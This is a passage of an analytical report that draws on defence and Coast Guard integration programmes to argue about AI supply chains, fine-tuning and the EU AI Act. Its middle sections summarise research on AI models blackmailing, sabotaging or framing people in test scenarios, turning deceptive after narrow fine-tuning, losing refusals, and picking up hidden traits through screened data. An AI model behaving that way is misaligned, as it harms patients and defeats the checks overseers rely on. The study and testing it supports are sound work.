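The Future Combat Systems contract required Boeing to make its best efforts, but not to deliver a working system. If the system fell short despite those efforts, the Army would still cover Boeing's costs and might still pay the whole fee. Most development contracts work this way, including the early Saturn ones, but Marshall remained responsible for the Saturn V as a whole. On Future Combat Systems, Boeing had the title of integrator but wasn't responsible for the result. The Army was responsible, but it had too few specialists to judge the work.

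Shared decisions made responsibility even less clear. The Army originally wanted each manned vehicle to weigh at most 24 tons so that a C-130 transport plane could carry it. When advanced armour that the Army was developing separately proved less effective than hoped, the Army and Boeing agreed to raise the limit to 29 tons, which required a larger plane. In 2004 the Army enlarged the programme, accepted responsibility for the extra cost and delay, and then paid Boeing its full incentive fee based on the new targets. Each decision may have been fair to Boeing, but together they made it hard to say what would count as a failure by Boeing.

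The Boeing unit that was integrating the programme also wrote its common operating software, which GAO compares to Microsoft Windows because every vehicle and sensor had to connect to it. The Army approved this arrangement. A second Boeing unit won the contract for the soldiers' display software in a competition that Boeing itself ran. A later version of the integration contract barred Boeing and SAIC from competing for any more work under it, but by then Boeing already had the operating software on which everyone else's work depended.

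Testing raised a similar problem. The integrator jointly led the organisation that tested prototypes, and Army testers worried that they could not be independent while working so closely with it. SAIC also had a separate contract to support the Pentagon office that oversees operational tests. The rules for that contract excluded companies significantly involved in developing the weapons. According to Washington Technology's *Army, SAIC too cozy on Future Combat Systems, IG says* (2010), SAIC told the Pentagon's inspector general that it was eligible because it did systems integration, not systems development. The inspector general disagreed, noting that the $11.4 billion spent on the programme's contracts by the end of 2007 came from the budget for research, development and testing. An SAIC spokeswoman called the analysis fundamentally flawed and said the report did not allege a conflict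 of interest.

SAIC's distinction is weak, because a company that helps decide how the parts will work together has an interest in a finding that they work, even if it makes none of the parts.

Estimates of the programme's investment cost rose from $77.2 billion in 2003 to $119.2 billion in 2005, and an independent estimate in 2006 was $150.5 billion or more. Senior Pentagon officials let the Army keep using its own lower figures. In June 2009 the Pentagon cancelled the programme and told the Army to split the work into separate programmes.

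The integrator was not to blame for all of this. When development began, all 49 of the programme's critical technologies were immature. RAND's *Lessons from the Army's Future Combat Systems Program* (2012), which the Army commissioned, found that nobody had done the technical analysis for most of the requirements before then. A public integrator as capable as Marshall would have struggled too, although it might have reported the problems sooner.

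### Deepwater

The Coast Guard's Deepwater programme is better evidence about having a contractor do the integrating, because ships and patrol aircraft were familiar technology. The plan was to replace or modernise more than 90 cutters and patrol boats and 200 aircraft. In June 2002 the Coast Guard gave the work to Integrated Coast Guard Systems, a joint venture of Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. The contract ran for five years, with up to five extensions of up to five years each.

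The Coast Guard specified what it wanted to be able to do, such as stopping illegal migrants at sea, and the company chose the ships and aircraft to do it. According to Coast Guard officials, the proposal came as a package, so they could not reject individual items.

The owners then did much of the work themselves. By September 2003 the joint company had passed more than 98 percent of its $596 million in orders to Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman. GAO's *Contract Management* (2004) found that the two firms were keeping more than 40 percent of that money for themselves or their subsidiaries. The firms alone decided whether to make something themselves or open it to competition, and they did not have to tell the Coast Guard beforehand.

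The Coast Guard rated the integrator's first year at 87 percent and paid $4.0 million of a possible $4.6 million bonus, despite documented problems with schedule, performance and cost. It excluded its own ship design specialist's comments from the score. The Coast Guard judged long-term savings by comparing costs with the integrator's own proposal plus 10 percent. That comparison could show whether the company was keeping to its plan, but not whether the plan was cheaper than buying ships in the ordinary way.

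One of the first projects was to lengthen 49 patrol boats from 110 feet to 123. The Coast Guard had eight of them converted, for about $96 million, and soon found structural problems. It halted the work in 2005 and took all eight out of service in November 2006 after finding more damage to the hulls. *Coast Guard Deepwater Acquisition Programs* (O'Rourke, 2012) reports that a former Lockheed engineer had meanwhile posted a video alleging four other faults. Government inspectors confirmed two of them.

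In 2004, before the worst of the damage came to light, GAO had noticed that when one of these boats performed badly, it was not always clear whose part was at fault. The integrator was responsible for the new 13 feet of hull and deck and for its other modifications, while the Coast Guard remained responsible for the engine and the original 110 feet. Assigning fault is harder with a fine-tuned model, because no one can find where the original model ends, as a surveyor can with a hull.

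The largest new ship, the National Security Cutter, also had design flaws that left parts of its hull too weak to last the planned 30 years at sea. The Coast Guard shares the blame with the contractor because it started construction even though its own people had warned it about these flaws.

Critics said that the contract let the integrator certify its own work. The president of Northrop Grumman's shipbuilding division denied that this had happened, except in some foreign contracts. GAO and the Defense Acquisition University, which trains the Pentagon's buyers, thought that a private integrator could work in principle, but that this contract gave the Coast Guard too little power to judge and control it. They may be right about the contract, but even with a well-written one, the customer needs somebody on its own side who can tell whether the contractor has kept to it.

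### Taking the work back

In April 2007 Admiral Thad Allen, the head of the Coast Guard, announced that the service would do the integrating itself. "We've relied too much on contractors to do the work of government," he said. The Coast Guard would scrap the eight boats and buy each type of ship and aircraft through a separate programme.

The Coast Guard then divided the integrator's duties among its own departments, as GAO's *Coast Guard* (2009) describes. One decided what ships and aircraft the service needed, others set and approved technical standards, and another managed the purchases and was accountable for the result. Allen also promised a larger role for the American Bureau of Shipping, an outside body that checks ships against technical standards. The joint company finished its existing orders, but the Coast Guard agreed to give it no new work after January 2011.

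The Coast Guard's staff soon found that the integrator had required the new patrol aircraft to be available more of the time than the Coast Guard's own standards required, which would have made them needlessly expensive to maintain. They also found that the programme's official budget of $24.2 billion was the integrator's forecast of its own contract costs. The Coast Guard's own estimates for some of the ships and aircraft were about $2.7 billion higher.

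However, the Coast Guard moved away from the integrator slowly. Lockheed Martin owned software in the first version of the fleet's communications system, so the Coast Guard depended on the company to maintain it and had to acquire some of the rights before it could consider inviting other bidders. Two years after Allen's announcement, 16 percent of the Coast Guard's acquisition posts were empty, including some for systems engineers, and it was filling the gap with more support contractors.

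The programme's other problems continued under public integration. The Coast Guard kept ordering ships before it had finished testing the first ones. In 2011 a House committee noted that the Coast Guard's major purchases would cost more than $28 billion and that 10 of the 12 with approved plans were behind schedule. The committee blamed uneven funding and changing requirements as well as failed designs.

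Congress meanwhile restricted the use of private integrators. Grasso sets out the main steps:

| Law | What it did |
|---|---|
| Defence act for 2006 | Defined two kinds of lead systems integrator and ordered a report on their use |
| Defence act for 2007 | Required limits on contractors acting as integrators |
| Defence act for 2008 | Restricted their use for major weapons; the Pentagon's rule of January 2010 banned future ones, with limited exceptions |
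| Weapons acquisition reform act, 2009 | Required new rules on integrators' conflicts of interest |
| Coast Guard bill, 2010 | Banned them in the Coast Guard, with some exceptions; it went to the President that October |

The Pentagon's head of procurement policy interpreted the 2007 act as barring an integrator from having a direct financial interest in developing or producing any individual part of the system. Boeing could not have met that condition on Future Combat Systems or under its TIE contract on Apollo.

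### A model provider as integrator

None of these programmes involved a modern AI supply chain, so their lesson for AI is an inference. Suppose a national health service buys triage assistants and similar tools from a dozen software firms and asks the laboratory that developed the most popular base model to integrate them.

The laboratory would know that model better than anyone else, which was more or less Mueller's reason for hiring Boeing. But it would also have to choose between recommending its own model and a rival's. It would write tests that its own product had to pass, and when an assistant ranked a patient wrongly, the laboratory would help decide whether the base model or the fine-tuning was at fault. Like Boeing with the Army's operating software, it would own the part that everything else relied on, and the health service might find it very hard to replace.

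Some of the software firms would probably be wary of it too. A firm that builds on several laboratories' models, or that expects this laboratory to launch a triage product, has good reason to keep its test results private. The integrator would then lack the information it needed most. A large cloud platform would face the same suspicion if it sold its own models or earned more when its customers used more computing power.

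The laboratory might still do the job honestly. There is no evidence that Boeing's TIE staff hid faults in the first stage. But the health service could not tell whether the laboratory was being honest unless it could check the work. Hiring an independent company with no model to sell would remove the worst of the conflict of interest, which was the purpose of the Pentagon's rule. The health service would still need somebody who could recognise bad advice.

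The health service would therefore need its own engineers to test each assistant as a complete product and repeat the tests when a supplier changed something. They would also need the authority to stop a hospital from using an assistant. They would not have to train a large model, just as Marshall did not have to build every stage. But Marshall did build some hardware itself, which suggests that the engineers should also fine-tune a few models to learn what a supplier can reasonably promise.

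A single hospital could not afford such a team, and the Coast Guard's experience suggests that even a national health service would need years to recruit one. In the meantime, the service could hire the laboratory as an adviser for a year at a time and keep the final decision for itself, roughly as NASA did with Boeing. That arrangement worked for NASA because it already had people who could disagree with Boeing, so the health service would need to hire at least a few engineers of its own first.

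## What fine-tuning does to a base model's safety

Experiments so far suggest that a laboratory's safety tests of a base model can't be relied on after another firm has trained the model further, unless the tests are repeated. The damage to safety varies a great deal and is sometimes slight. Even if the laboratory had tested its model thoroughly, a health service with its own engineers would therefore probably need to repeat those tests as well as test what the software firm had added. Reusing the laboratory's results would also require the laboratory to be able to specify and test its model's safe behaviour.

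### How fine-tuning changes the weights

A language model calculates how probable each possible next word is, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Its weights determine those probabilities. To fine-tune the model for triage, the software firm collects examples, each with an input (a patient's notes) and a wanted answer (the priority a senior nurse gave). A computer then does the following:

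1. It runs a batch of inputs through the model and finds how probable the model made each wanted answer.

2. It works out, for each weight it may change, whether raising or lowering that weight would make the wanted answers more probable.

3. It moves all those weights a small step in the helpful direction.

4. It repeats this with the next batch, usually going through the whole collection at least once.

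Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as a search for the best change to the original weights. With W for the original weights and Δ for the change, training looks for the Δ that minimises:

loss = − Σ log p(wanted answer | input; W + Δ)

The loss is summed only over the firm's examples. A target answer adds nothing to the loss if the model already assigns it a probability of 1, and adds a lot if the model assigns it a low probability. If those examples include no dangerous requests, nothing in the training directly rewards the model for continuing to refuse them.

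Many firms use a cheaper method called LoRA, which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them. A model's weights sit in large grids, and Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, give the rule for one grid:

new grid = W + (α/r) × B × A

B is a tall, narrow grid, and A is a short, wide one. The rank, r, is the number of columns in B, and α sets the strength of the change. Suppose W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. At rank 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many. But multiplying them produces a grid the size of W, so adding it to W can change every weight.

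The firm can keep LoRA's two matrices, B and A, in a separate file and remove them to get the original model back, so LoRA looks a little like a bolted-on part. While B and A are in use, though, their effect mixes with the original weights in many of the model's weight matrices.

Joining Douglas's third stage to North American's second did not change the second stage's welds. It did put new loads on them, and pogo vibrations had shown that sound parts could shake one another dangerously. But an inspector could still confirm that the second stage was the one that had passed its tests. Fine-tuning is more like Douglas changing the thickness of the metal throughout North American's stage to make its own stage work better.

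### What a component guarantee promises

Engineers can build large systems from other companies' parts because a good part is guaranteed to work a certain way if its inputs meet the right conditions. The switches in Apollo 13's oxygen tank, for example, were guaranteed to open before the tank overheated, as long as the power supply was within their rating.

The supplier shows that A leads to G and the buyer makes sure that A holds, so neither has to repeat the other's tests. On Apollo 13 the buyer failed to make sure that A held, so the switch maker's promise was still true but no longer applied.

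The promise also assumes that the buyer installs the same part the supplier tested, a condition so obvious that hardware engineers might not write it down. A customer who had filed down the switch's contacts could not have relied on its rating. Fine-tuning breaks this condition even if the inputs stay within A.

A laboratory could write a guarantee for the base model itself. It might say that, in English conversations of up to twenty pages, the model refuses at least 99 percent of requests on a list of prohibited subjects. This would leave out much of what a hospital means by safe, such as not sounding certain when the notes are unclear, but it would be specific enough to test. The trouble comes when the laboratory's customer wants to reuse the result:

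1. The laboratory gives the model a few hundred dangerous requests and counts the refusals. The count describes the model with weights W.

2. The software firm trains the model and sells the version with weights W+Δ. The same request now goes through different calculations, which may produce a different answer.

3. To carry the old result over, somebody needs a further fact linking the two versions, for example that no change of this kind can lower refusals by more than one percentage point.

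4. The laboratory's test can't supply that fact, because it did not involve Δ. The software firm's training can't supply it either, because the loss covered only the firm's own examples.

Without the fact in step 3, the old result is logically compatible with any refusal rate for the new version. Engineers often have this kind of fact for metal parts, because they can calculate how much strength a beam loses when they make it slightly thinner. None of the studies below provides one for language models.

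A toy model with two weights shows how training on harmless data can make a model less safe. Suppose the model scores each request as 2 × danger + 0 × clinical wording, and refuses if the score is above 1. The software firm trains it on ordinary consultations, which it should always answer. This training lowers the scores of clinically worded requests by reducing the second weight from 0 to −0.5.

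| Request | Danger | Clinical wording | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patient question | 0.1 | 1 | 0.2 (answers) | −0.3 (answers) |
| Dangerous request in everyday words | 0.6 | 0 | 1.2 (refuses) | 1.2 (refuses) |
| The same request in clinical words | 0.6 | 1 | 1.2 (refuses) | 0.7 (answers) |

The firm's training data contained nothing dangerous, and the product still works for ordinary patients, so neither would reveal the fault. Repeating a safety test written in everyday words would not reveal it either.

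Real models have billions of weights, and none is labelled "clinical wording" or anything like it. The laboratory's result is still useful evidence about the new version. If a hundred similar fine-tunes of the same model had kept their refusals, we could reasonably expect the next one to keep them too. But that would be a forecast from past results, which are mixed.

### Harmless data and weaker refusals

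Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on popular collections of harmless examples. Alpaca and Dolly contain everyday instructions with good answers, and LLaVA-Instruct contains questions about images. The researchers then gave each model 330 harmful requests, 30 from each of 11 categories that Meta or OpenAI prohibited. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and the table gives the share that scored 5.

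| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, LLaVA-Instruct | 0% | 18.8% |

In the first row, the number of harmful answers rose from about 18 to about 105. A single pass through the data was enough to cause this, so the amount of computing used is a poor guide to how much safety is lost. The EU bases a threshold for firms that modify models on that amount. Mixing 250 to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour into the Alpaca data lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers to between 20 and 22 percent, still far above its rate before fine-tuning.

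Those models are now obsolete, so their exact rates are mainly of historical interest, but newer medical models show similar losses. *SafeTune* (2026) describes a small Llama model, similar to the triage assistant, that was fine-tuned on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors. Before fine-tuning, the model refused 87.0 percent of the requests in HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Afterwards, it refused 57.5 percent. Its score on a medical multiple-choice test fell only from 52.5 to 50.6 percent, so a software firm that checked only medical knowledge would have missed the drop in refusals.

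Two other tests found medically fine-tuned Qwen3 models less safe than the originals. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, fine-tuning lowered the safety score from 5.60 to 4.50 for a smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for a larger one. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) tested another medical version of the smaller model, which did worse than the original on every safety-related measure.

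The effect varies in size and even in direction. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested two medical versions of the same Llama model. The score for unsafe responses was 1.6 before fine-tuning and rose to 61.2 in one version, UltraMedical, but only to 4.8 in the other. Yet *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found UltraMedical safer than the model it was based on, while three other medical families were worse. The two studies used different tests and perhaps different versions of UltraMedical. Still, a buyer can infer very little about a model's safety from the fact that it has had medical fine-tuning.

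Several groups are working on repairs that move some of the weights part of the way back toward their values before fine-tuning. In *SafeTune*'s comparison, one method raised the clinical model's refusals on HarmBench from 57.5 to 72.0 percent with little loss of medical skill. Another raised them only to 60.0 percent and made refusals worse on a second test. A third, which adjusts each layer of the model separately, did best. One repair, applied at full strength without calibration, cut refusals to 13.5 percent and the medical score to 20.7 percent. Because a repair also changes the weights, it needs the same tests as the fine-tuning did.

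### Misbehaviour far from the training data

A careful firm might think to check a fine-tuned model for weaker refusals, but fine-tuning can also cause stranger faults. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported fine-tuning GPT-4o to write code with security holes without mentioning the holes. The model then sometimes gave hostile or power-hungry answers to questions unrelated to code. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, and *Nature* later published their paper.

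*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 20 percent on eight questions that Betley and colleagues had picked because the answers were interesting, but 6 percent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. The original study also included a control in which the same code had an educational purpose. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), this removed most of the effect, which suggests that the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. A later study of open models found a less clear-cut result with the educational version.

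Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models. For each model, they compared a version trained on insecure code with one trained on secure code, which separates the effect of the bad code from the effect of fine-tuning in general. Each version completed 240 unfinished sentences three times, on subjects such as deception and power, and another AI model scored the 720 results. They also ran several existing tests on GPT-4o, including these three:

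| Test of GPT-4o (higher is better) | Original | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | 99.0% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Avoiding common falsehoods | 75.5% | 83.0% | 63.5% |
| Deception test | 51.4% | 50.0% | 26.9% |

The insecure version had 7.5 percent of its answers classed as misaligned, compared with 0.2 percent for the secure version. A fine-tuner that repeated only the refusal test would have approved the insecure version.

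The effect was much rarer in the open models. Only two of the 12 showed it in both of their training runs, and three more showed it in only one. Each model's two runs differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. A software firm could therefore train the same model twice on the same records and get one version that passed its tests and one that failed.

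Researchers disagree about whether larger models are more vulnerable. Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent misalignment only in models with more than 200 billion weights, but they tested few models that large. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tested eight open models with 13 sets of training data and found no clear relationship with size. It also found that a model with a low overall rate of misalignment could still change greatly in one kind of behaviour, and that deception increased most consistently. But the study trained each combination of model and data only once, and Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that one run is not enough.

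There is also some doubt about how stable the effect is. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples at first seemed to correct a misaligned model almost immediately. The researchers later traced most of the apparent improvement to a difference in response length. A fine-tuner could make the same mistake and think it had fixed a fault.

Schreiber and Goldstein propose saving copies of the model during training and using one from before the misalignment appears. Seven training runs produced misalignment, and in five of them an earlier copy had at least 90 percent of the new skill and no significant misalignment. That is encouraging, but "no significant misalignment" means only that the test detected no difference between the copy and the secure version.

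Stopping training early worked less well for medicine. All 12 models trained on reckless medical advice became misaligned, and no early copy had 90 percent of the skill without being misaligned. No sensible firm would choose reckless advice as training data, but old hospital records could contain some bad decisions. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried other training schedules for one narrow task and found no run that learned the task equally well and was clearly better aligned. Stopping early is easy and worth trying, but a firm should not assume that it has worked.

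### Traits that pass through unrelated data

The software firm might have too few records of sick children and use another AI model to write artificial ones. Its staff could read every record before training on them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that reading may not be enough, through an effect they called subliminal learning. Nief and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, and then ask it to continue lists of numbers.

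2. They discard every answer that contains anything except properly formatted numbers.

3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the numbers that remain.

4. They ask the student for its favourite animal, and it names cats more often than before.

*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that the filtering removed between 23 and 38 percent of the number data in the original experiments, and that the effect also appeared with computer code and written reasoning.

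The teacher and student in the original work were closely related models. In August, *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argued that transfer requires the two to start from the same weights. Two months later, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reported transfer between models that differed in starting weights, training data and size. These models were small, but the experimental evidence outweighs the earlier argument, so choosing an unrelated teacher may not protect the software firm.

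Fortunately, subliminal learning is fragile. Nief and colleagues trained students on sets of 10,000 examples and collected 5,000 answers from each. The effect vanished when they trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) found that the effect was stronger for some traits than others and nearly absent in one model, but it calls its findings on where the effect occurs "suggestive rather than exhaustive". *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) also found that the student may pick up a related trait instead of the teacher's own, so a test that looks only for the teacher's trait can miss the effect.

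Nief and colleagues trained a student model with a particular system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of each conversation. The student named wolves in up to 97.9 percent of its answers with that prompt in place, but in only 13.0 percent when it was removed. Favourite animals and colours are weak evidence about triage, but tests of a triage assistant should still include the exact instructions that the hospital will use, because a test without them could miss most of a fault.

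### Safety training that carries over

The training described so far damaged behaviour in other areas, but Anthropic has found that training can also improve it. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional scenarios in which an AI could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Training a Claude model on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. When the example answers also explained the values behind the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 percent.

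Their most efficient training data, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, looked quite different from the test. About 3 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of this data worked as well as about 85 million tokens of the test-like scenarios, and did better on a broader assessment of the model's behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and stories about well-behaved AIs lowered the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Improvements from this sort of training lasted through a later training stage.

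This is the best evidence that a laboratory might one day sell a model whose safety survives its customers' changes. The evidence is indirect, because Anthropic did the later training itself and aimed it at making the model less harmful. A software firm would instead train the model to rank patients quickly, which nobody tested. Kutasov and colleagues also warn that their scenarios cover a limited set of failures and that other laboratories may get different results.

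Repairs may also become easier. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents design training to correct ten known faults, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they outperformed methods designed by 28 experienced human researchers. However, each of the ten faults already had a public test, which a new fault in a triage assistant would lack.

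The effect of fine-tuning also depends on the model's earlier training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models given identical safety fine-tuning could end up with different values if they had first been trained on different documents about how they should behave. A software firm that finds a safe way to fine-tune this year's base model therefore can't assume that the same data and settings will be safe for next year's.

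Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, another Anthropic team was less optimistic. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. He also worries that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the text may catch fewer problems. His team wants to examine models' internal calculations, partly to predict the effects of training.

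The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found some kinds of training that carry over well, but the first kind they tried carried over badly. If Anthropic, with full access to its models and their training history, can't yet reliably predict whether training will carry over well, a small software firm probably can't either.

### Hosted models and downloaded weights

Who can check for these problems depends on whether the software firm uploads its examples for the laboratory to train on or downloads the weights and trains the model itself.

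| Possible check | Hosted fine-tuning | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the training data | The laboratory can do it | Only the firm can, unless it shares its data |
| Add examples of safe behaviour | The laboratory can require it | The firm can choose to |
| Test the finished model | Both can | Only the firm can, unless it shares the model |
| Test copies saved during training | The laboratory can; the firm needs its permission | The firm can |
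| Repair the weights directly | The laboratory can | The firm can |
| Stop an unsafe version | The laboratory can | The laboratory can't recall it |

A laboratory that hosts a fine-tuned model has some of the access that Marshall's resident managers had in contractors' plants. It could refuse to release any version that failed a safety test. But it may know little about triage, and a hospital may have good legal reasons not to let the laboratory read patients' records.

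A more basic weakness of screening the data is that harmless examples can damage safety but contain nothing for a filter to find, as *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) notes. The GPT-3.5 Turbo results in Qi and colleagues' study came from OpenAI's hosted service, which was already screening customers' data in 2023. Testing the finished model is a better safeguard because it doesn't depend on knowing in advance which data will damage safety.

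Using a hosted service also limits what the fine-tuner can do. OpenAI's service gave Schreiber and Goldstein only the final version of GPT-4o, so they could not look for a safer version from earlier in training. Instead they trained in smaller steps, at 3 percent of the usual learning rate. This removed 76.5 percent of the misalignment and kept 97.7 percent of the skill. They want hosting companies to provide the intermediate versions, which seems a modest request.

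A laboratory that releases its weights can't realistically track what happens to them. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) counted about 2,700 models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, that people had labelled as derived from four small base models. Private versions would add to that number. Qi and colleagues suggest a licence could require fine-tuners to pass certain safety tests before releasing their versions, but they admit this would be hard to enforce.

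Downloading the model has one safety advantage for the hospital, because the software firm can keep exactly the version it tested and the laboratory can't change it.

### What a fine-tuner can test after each change

The software firm can't inherit the laboratory's guarantee, but it can test its own version. After each change to the weights, the system prompt or the base model, it could do the following:

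1. **Repeat the refusal tests on the old and new versions.** The requests should include some in the clinical language that nurses use, and the firm should run them with the hospital's exact system prompt. Even a perfect result has limits. If a model fails none of *n* randomly chosen requests, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. For 330 requests that is 0.9 percent, or nine failures in every thousand. Test requests are also not a random sample of what nurses will type.

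2. **Test honesty and other behaviour as well as refusals.** The insecure version of GPT-4o passed its refusal test and did badly on deception. The firm should report each behaviour separately, since an average can hide a large change in one of them. It should also have people check some of the scoring. When Schreiber and Goldstein had two AI models score the same 100 answers, the two agreed only moderately.

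3. **Test triage itself.** Doctors and nurses could write cases with very long notes, contradictory facts, negations ("no chest pain") and sick children, and compare the assistant's rankings with their own. This is the test that the laboratory is least able to do for them, and it will still miss whatever the staff don't think of.

4. **Train more than once.** Two or three runs with different random seeds would show whether the result was partly luck. The firm should then test the particular copy it intends to sell, because a good result from one run does not cover another.

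5. **Keep some tests back.** If the firm retrains the model until it passes a test, the test becomes much less informative. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on cases like their test improved the score without improving separate audits. Somebody other than the people doing the training should hold a second set and use it sparingly.

Small firms could afford most of this, though repeated training runs and doctors' time would become expensive. The results would apply only to the version tested, so the firm would need a record of the exact weights, system prompt and test results for each hospital, much as Marshall needed an exact record of each rocket. If the laboratory replaced the base model, the firm would have to fine-tune the new one and repeat all the tests.

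## The EU AI Act's division of duties

A small software firm that has promised a hospital a triage assistant by spring may well skip the tests that fine-tuning makes necessary, unless someone can require them. The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on who must do what along an AI supply chain. It entered into force in August 2024, but its rules take effect in stages. In July 2026 lawmakers postponed most of the rules that would cover the triage assistant, so as of December 2026 much of the division of duties does not yet apply.

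### Legal roles

The Act treats models and systems separately. A general-purpose AI model can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many products. A system is what people use, such as a triage assistant with its screens, instructions and stated purpose.

A provider develops a model or system, or has someone else develop it, and supplies it under its own name, whether for money or free. The laboratory is the provider of the model, and the software firm of the system. A deployer uses a system in its work, as the hospital does. The Act also covers importers, which bring systems in from outside the EU, and distributors, which supply them within it.

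The Act has no role called "fine-tuner". A firm that fine-tunes a model may be the provider of a system, the provider of a new model, or both, depending on what it sells and how much it has changed the model.

The heaviest duties concern high-risk systems. A system can qualify because its use is listed in Annex III, which includes emergency patient triage, or because it belongs to a product that needs an outside inspection under another EU law, such as the one on medical devices. The triage assistant probably qualifies on both grounds.

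The provider of a high-risk system has the job closest to an integrator's. It must manage the system's risks, check the data used for training and testing, make human oversight possible, and show that the finished system is accurate and robust. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Afterwards it must monitor the system in use and report serious incidents. On the Saturn V, the customer did this job and could overrule the contractors it had chosen. The Act gives the job to a seller, which may be the smallest company in the chain.

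### What the laboratory must hand over

The laboratory must prepare two sets of documents. One describes the model's training, testing and evaluation results. The laboratory must give this set, on request, to national authorities and to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The other set is for firms that intend to build the model into their own systems. *Article 53* requires this set to give them "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and to enable them to meet their own legal duties.

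The European Commission's *Annex XII* lists the minimum contents of the second set. They include:

- the tasks the model is for, and the kinds of system it can go into
- the licence and the rules on acceptable use
- the release date and the versions of relevant software
- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the tools and infrastructure that a firm needs to integrate the model
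- the type and origin of the training and testing data

The list does not include the results of the laboratory's safety tests, so the firm that has to make the product safe has no explicit right to them, although the regulator can obtain them. The general wording may help the firm, because the laboratory could hardly explain its model's limitations without giving some results, but the firm would have to argue this with a supplier it depends on.

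Annex XII resembles an interface control document in some ways. A statement of maximum input size is useful, much as a voltage rating is, but the software firm can't learn from it how well the model reads a forty-page file within that limit. The more important difference is that the laboratory writes its documentation alone, whereas Douglas could not alter an agreed interface without IBM's consent. The laboratory must keep the documentation up to date, but Annex XII doesn't require advance notice of a change, so the firm may learn about a new version after its customers have started using it.

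A laboratory that releases its model's weights and other key information under a free and open-source licence need not produce either set of documents, unless the model poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act*, the Act presumes systemic risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission is reviewing that threshold.

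Article 55 adds duties for those models. The laboratory must evaluate its model, including by having people try to make it misbehave, and must assess and reduce systemic risks. It must also track and report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. The definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* limits systemic risk to dangers that come from the most capable models, have a significant effect on the EU market and can spread at scale along the supply chain. That could include a model helping people make weapons, but probably not one misreading "no chest pain" in one hospital's notes, so the laboratory's strictest testing duties may not cover the fault that kills the patient.

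### When a customer becomes the provider

Another firm can take over the provider's duties for a high-risk system. The European Commission's *Article 25* gives three ways for a distributor, importer, deployer or other party to do so:

1. It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.

2. It substantially modifies such a system, and the system remains high-risk.

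3. It changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, and the new purpose makes it so.

The original provider then stops being the legal provider of that system, but it must help the new provider. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk rules and spelled out this help in more detail. The original provider must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing. The managers who cleared Apollo 13's oxygen tank to fly lacked this kind of information.

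However, the original provider owes no such help if it has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use may be enough. The exception protects a provider whose customer ignores a fair warning, but it also gives every provider an easy way to avoid helping.

The Act also requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party whose model, tools, services or components it uses. The agreement must set out the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Free and open-source tools are exempt, except for general-purpose models. It is hard to see how this will work for a laboratory that lets anybody download its weights and doesn't know who has them.

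The Omnibus also made breaches of these cooperation duties punishable by fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, which the software firm can cite in a negotiation. The AI Office may also publish voluntary model contract terms.

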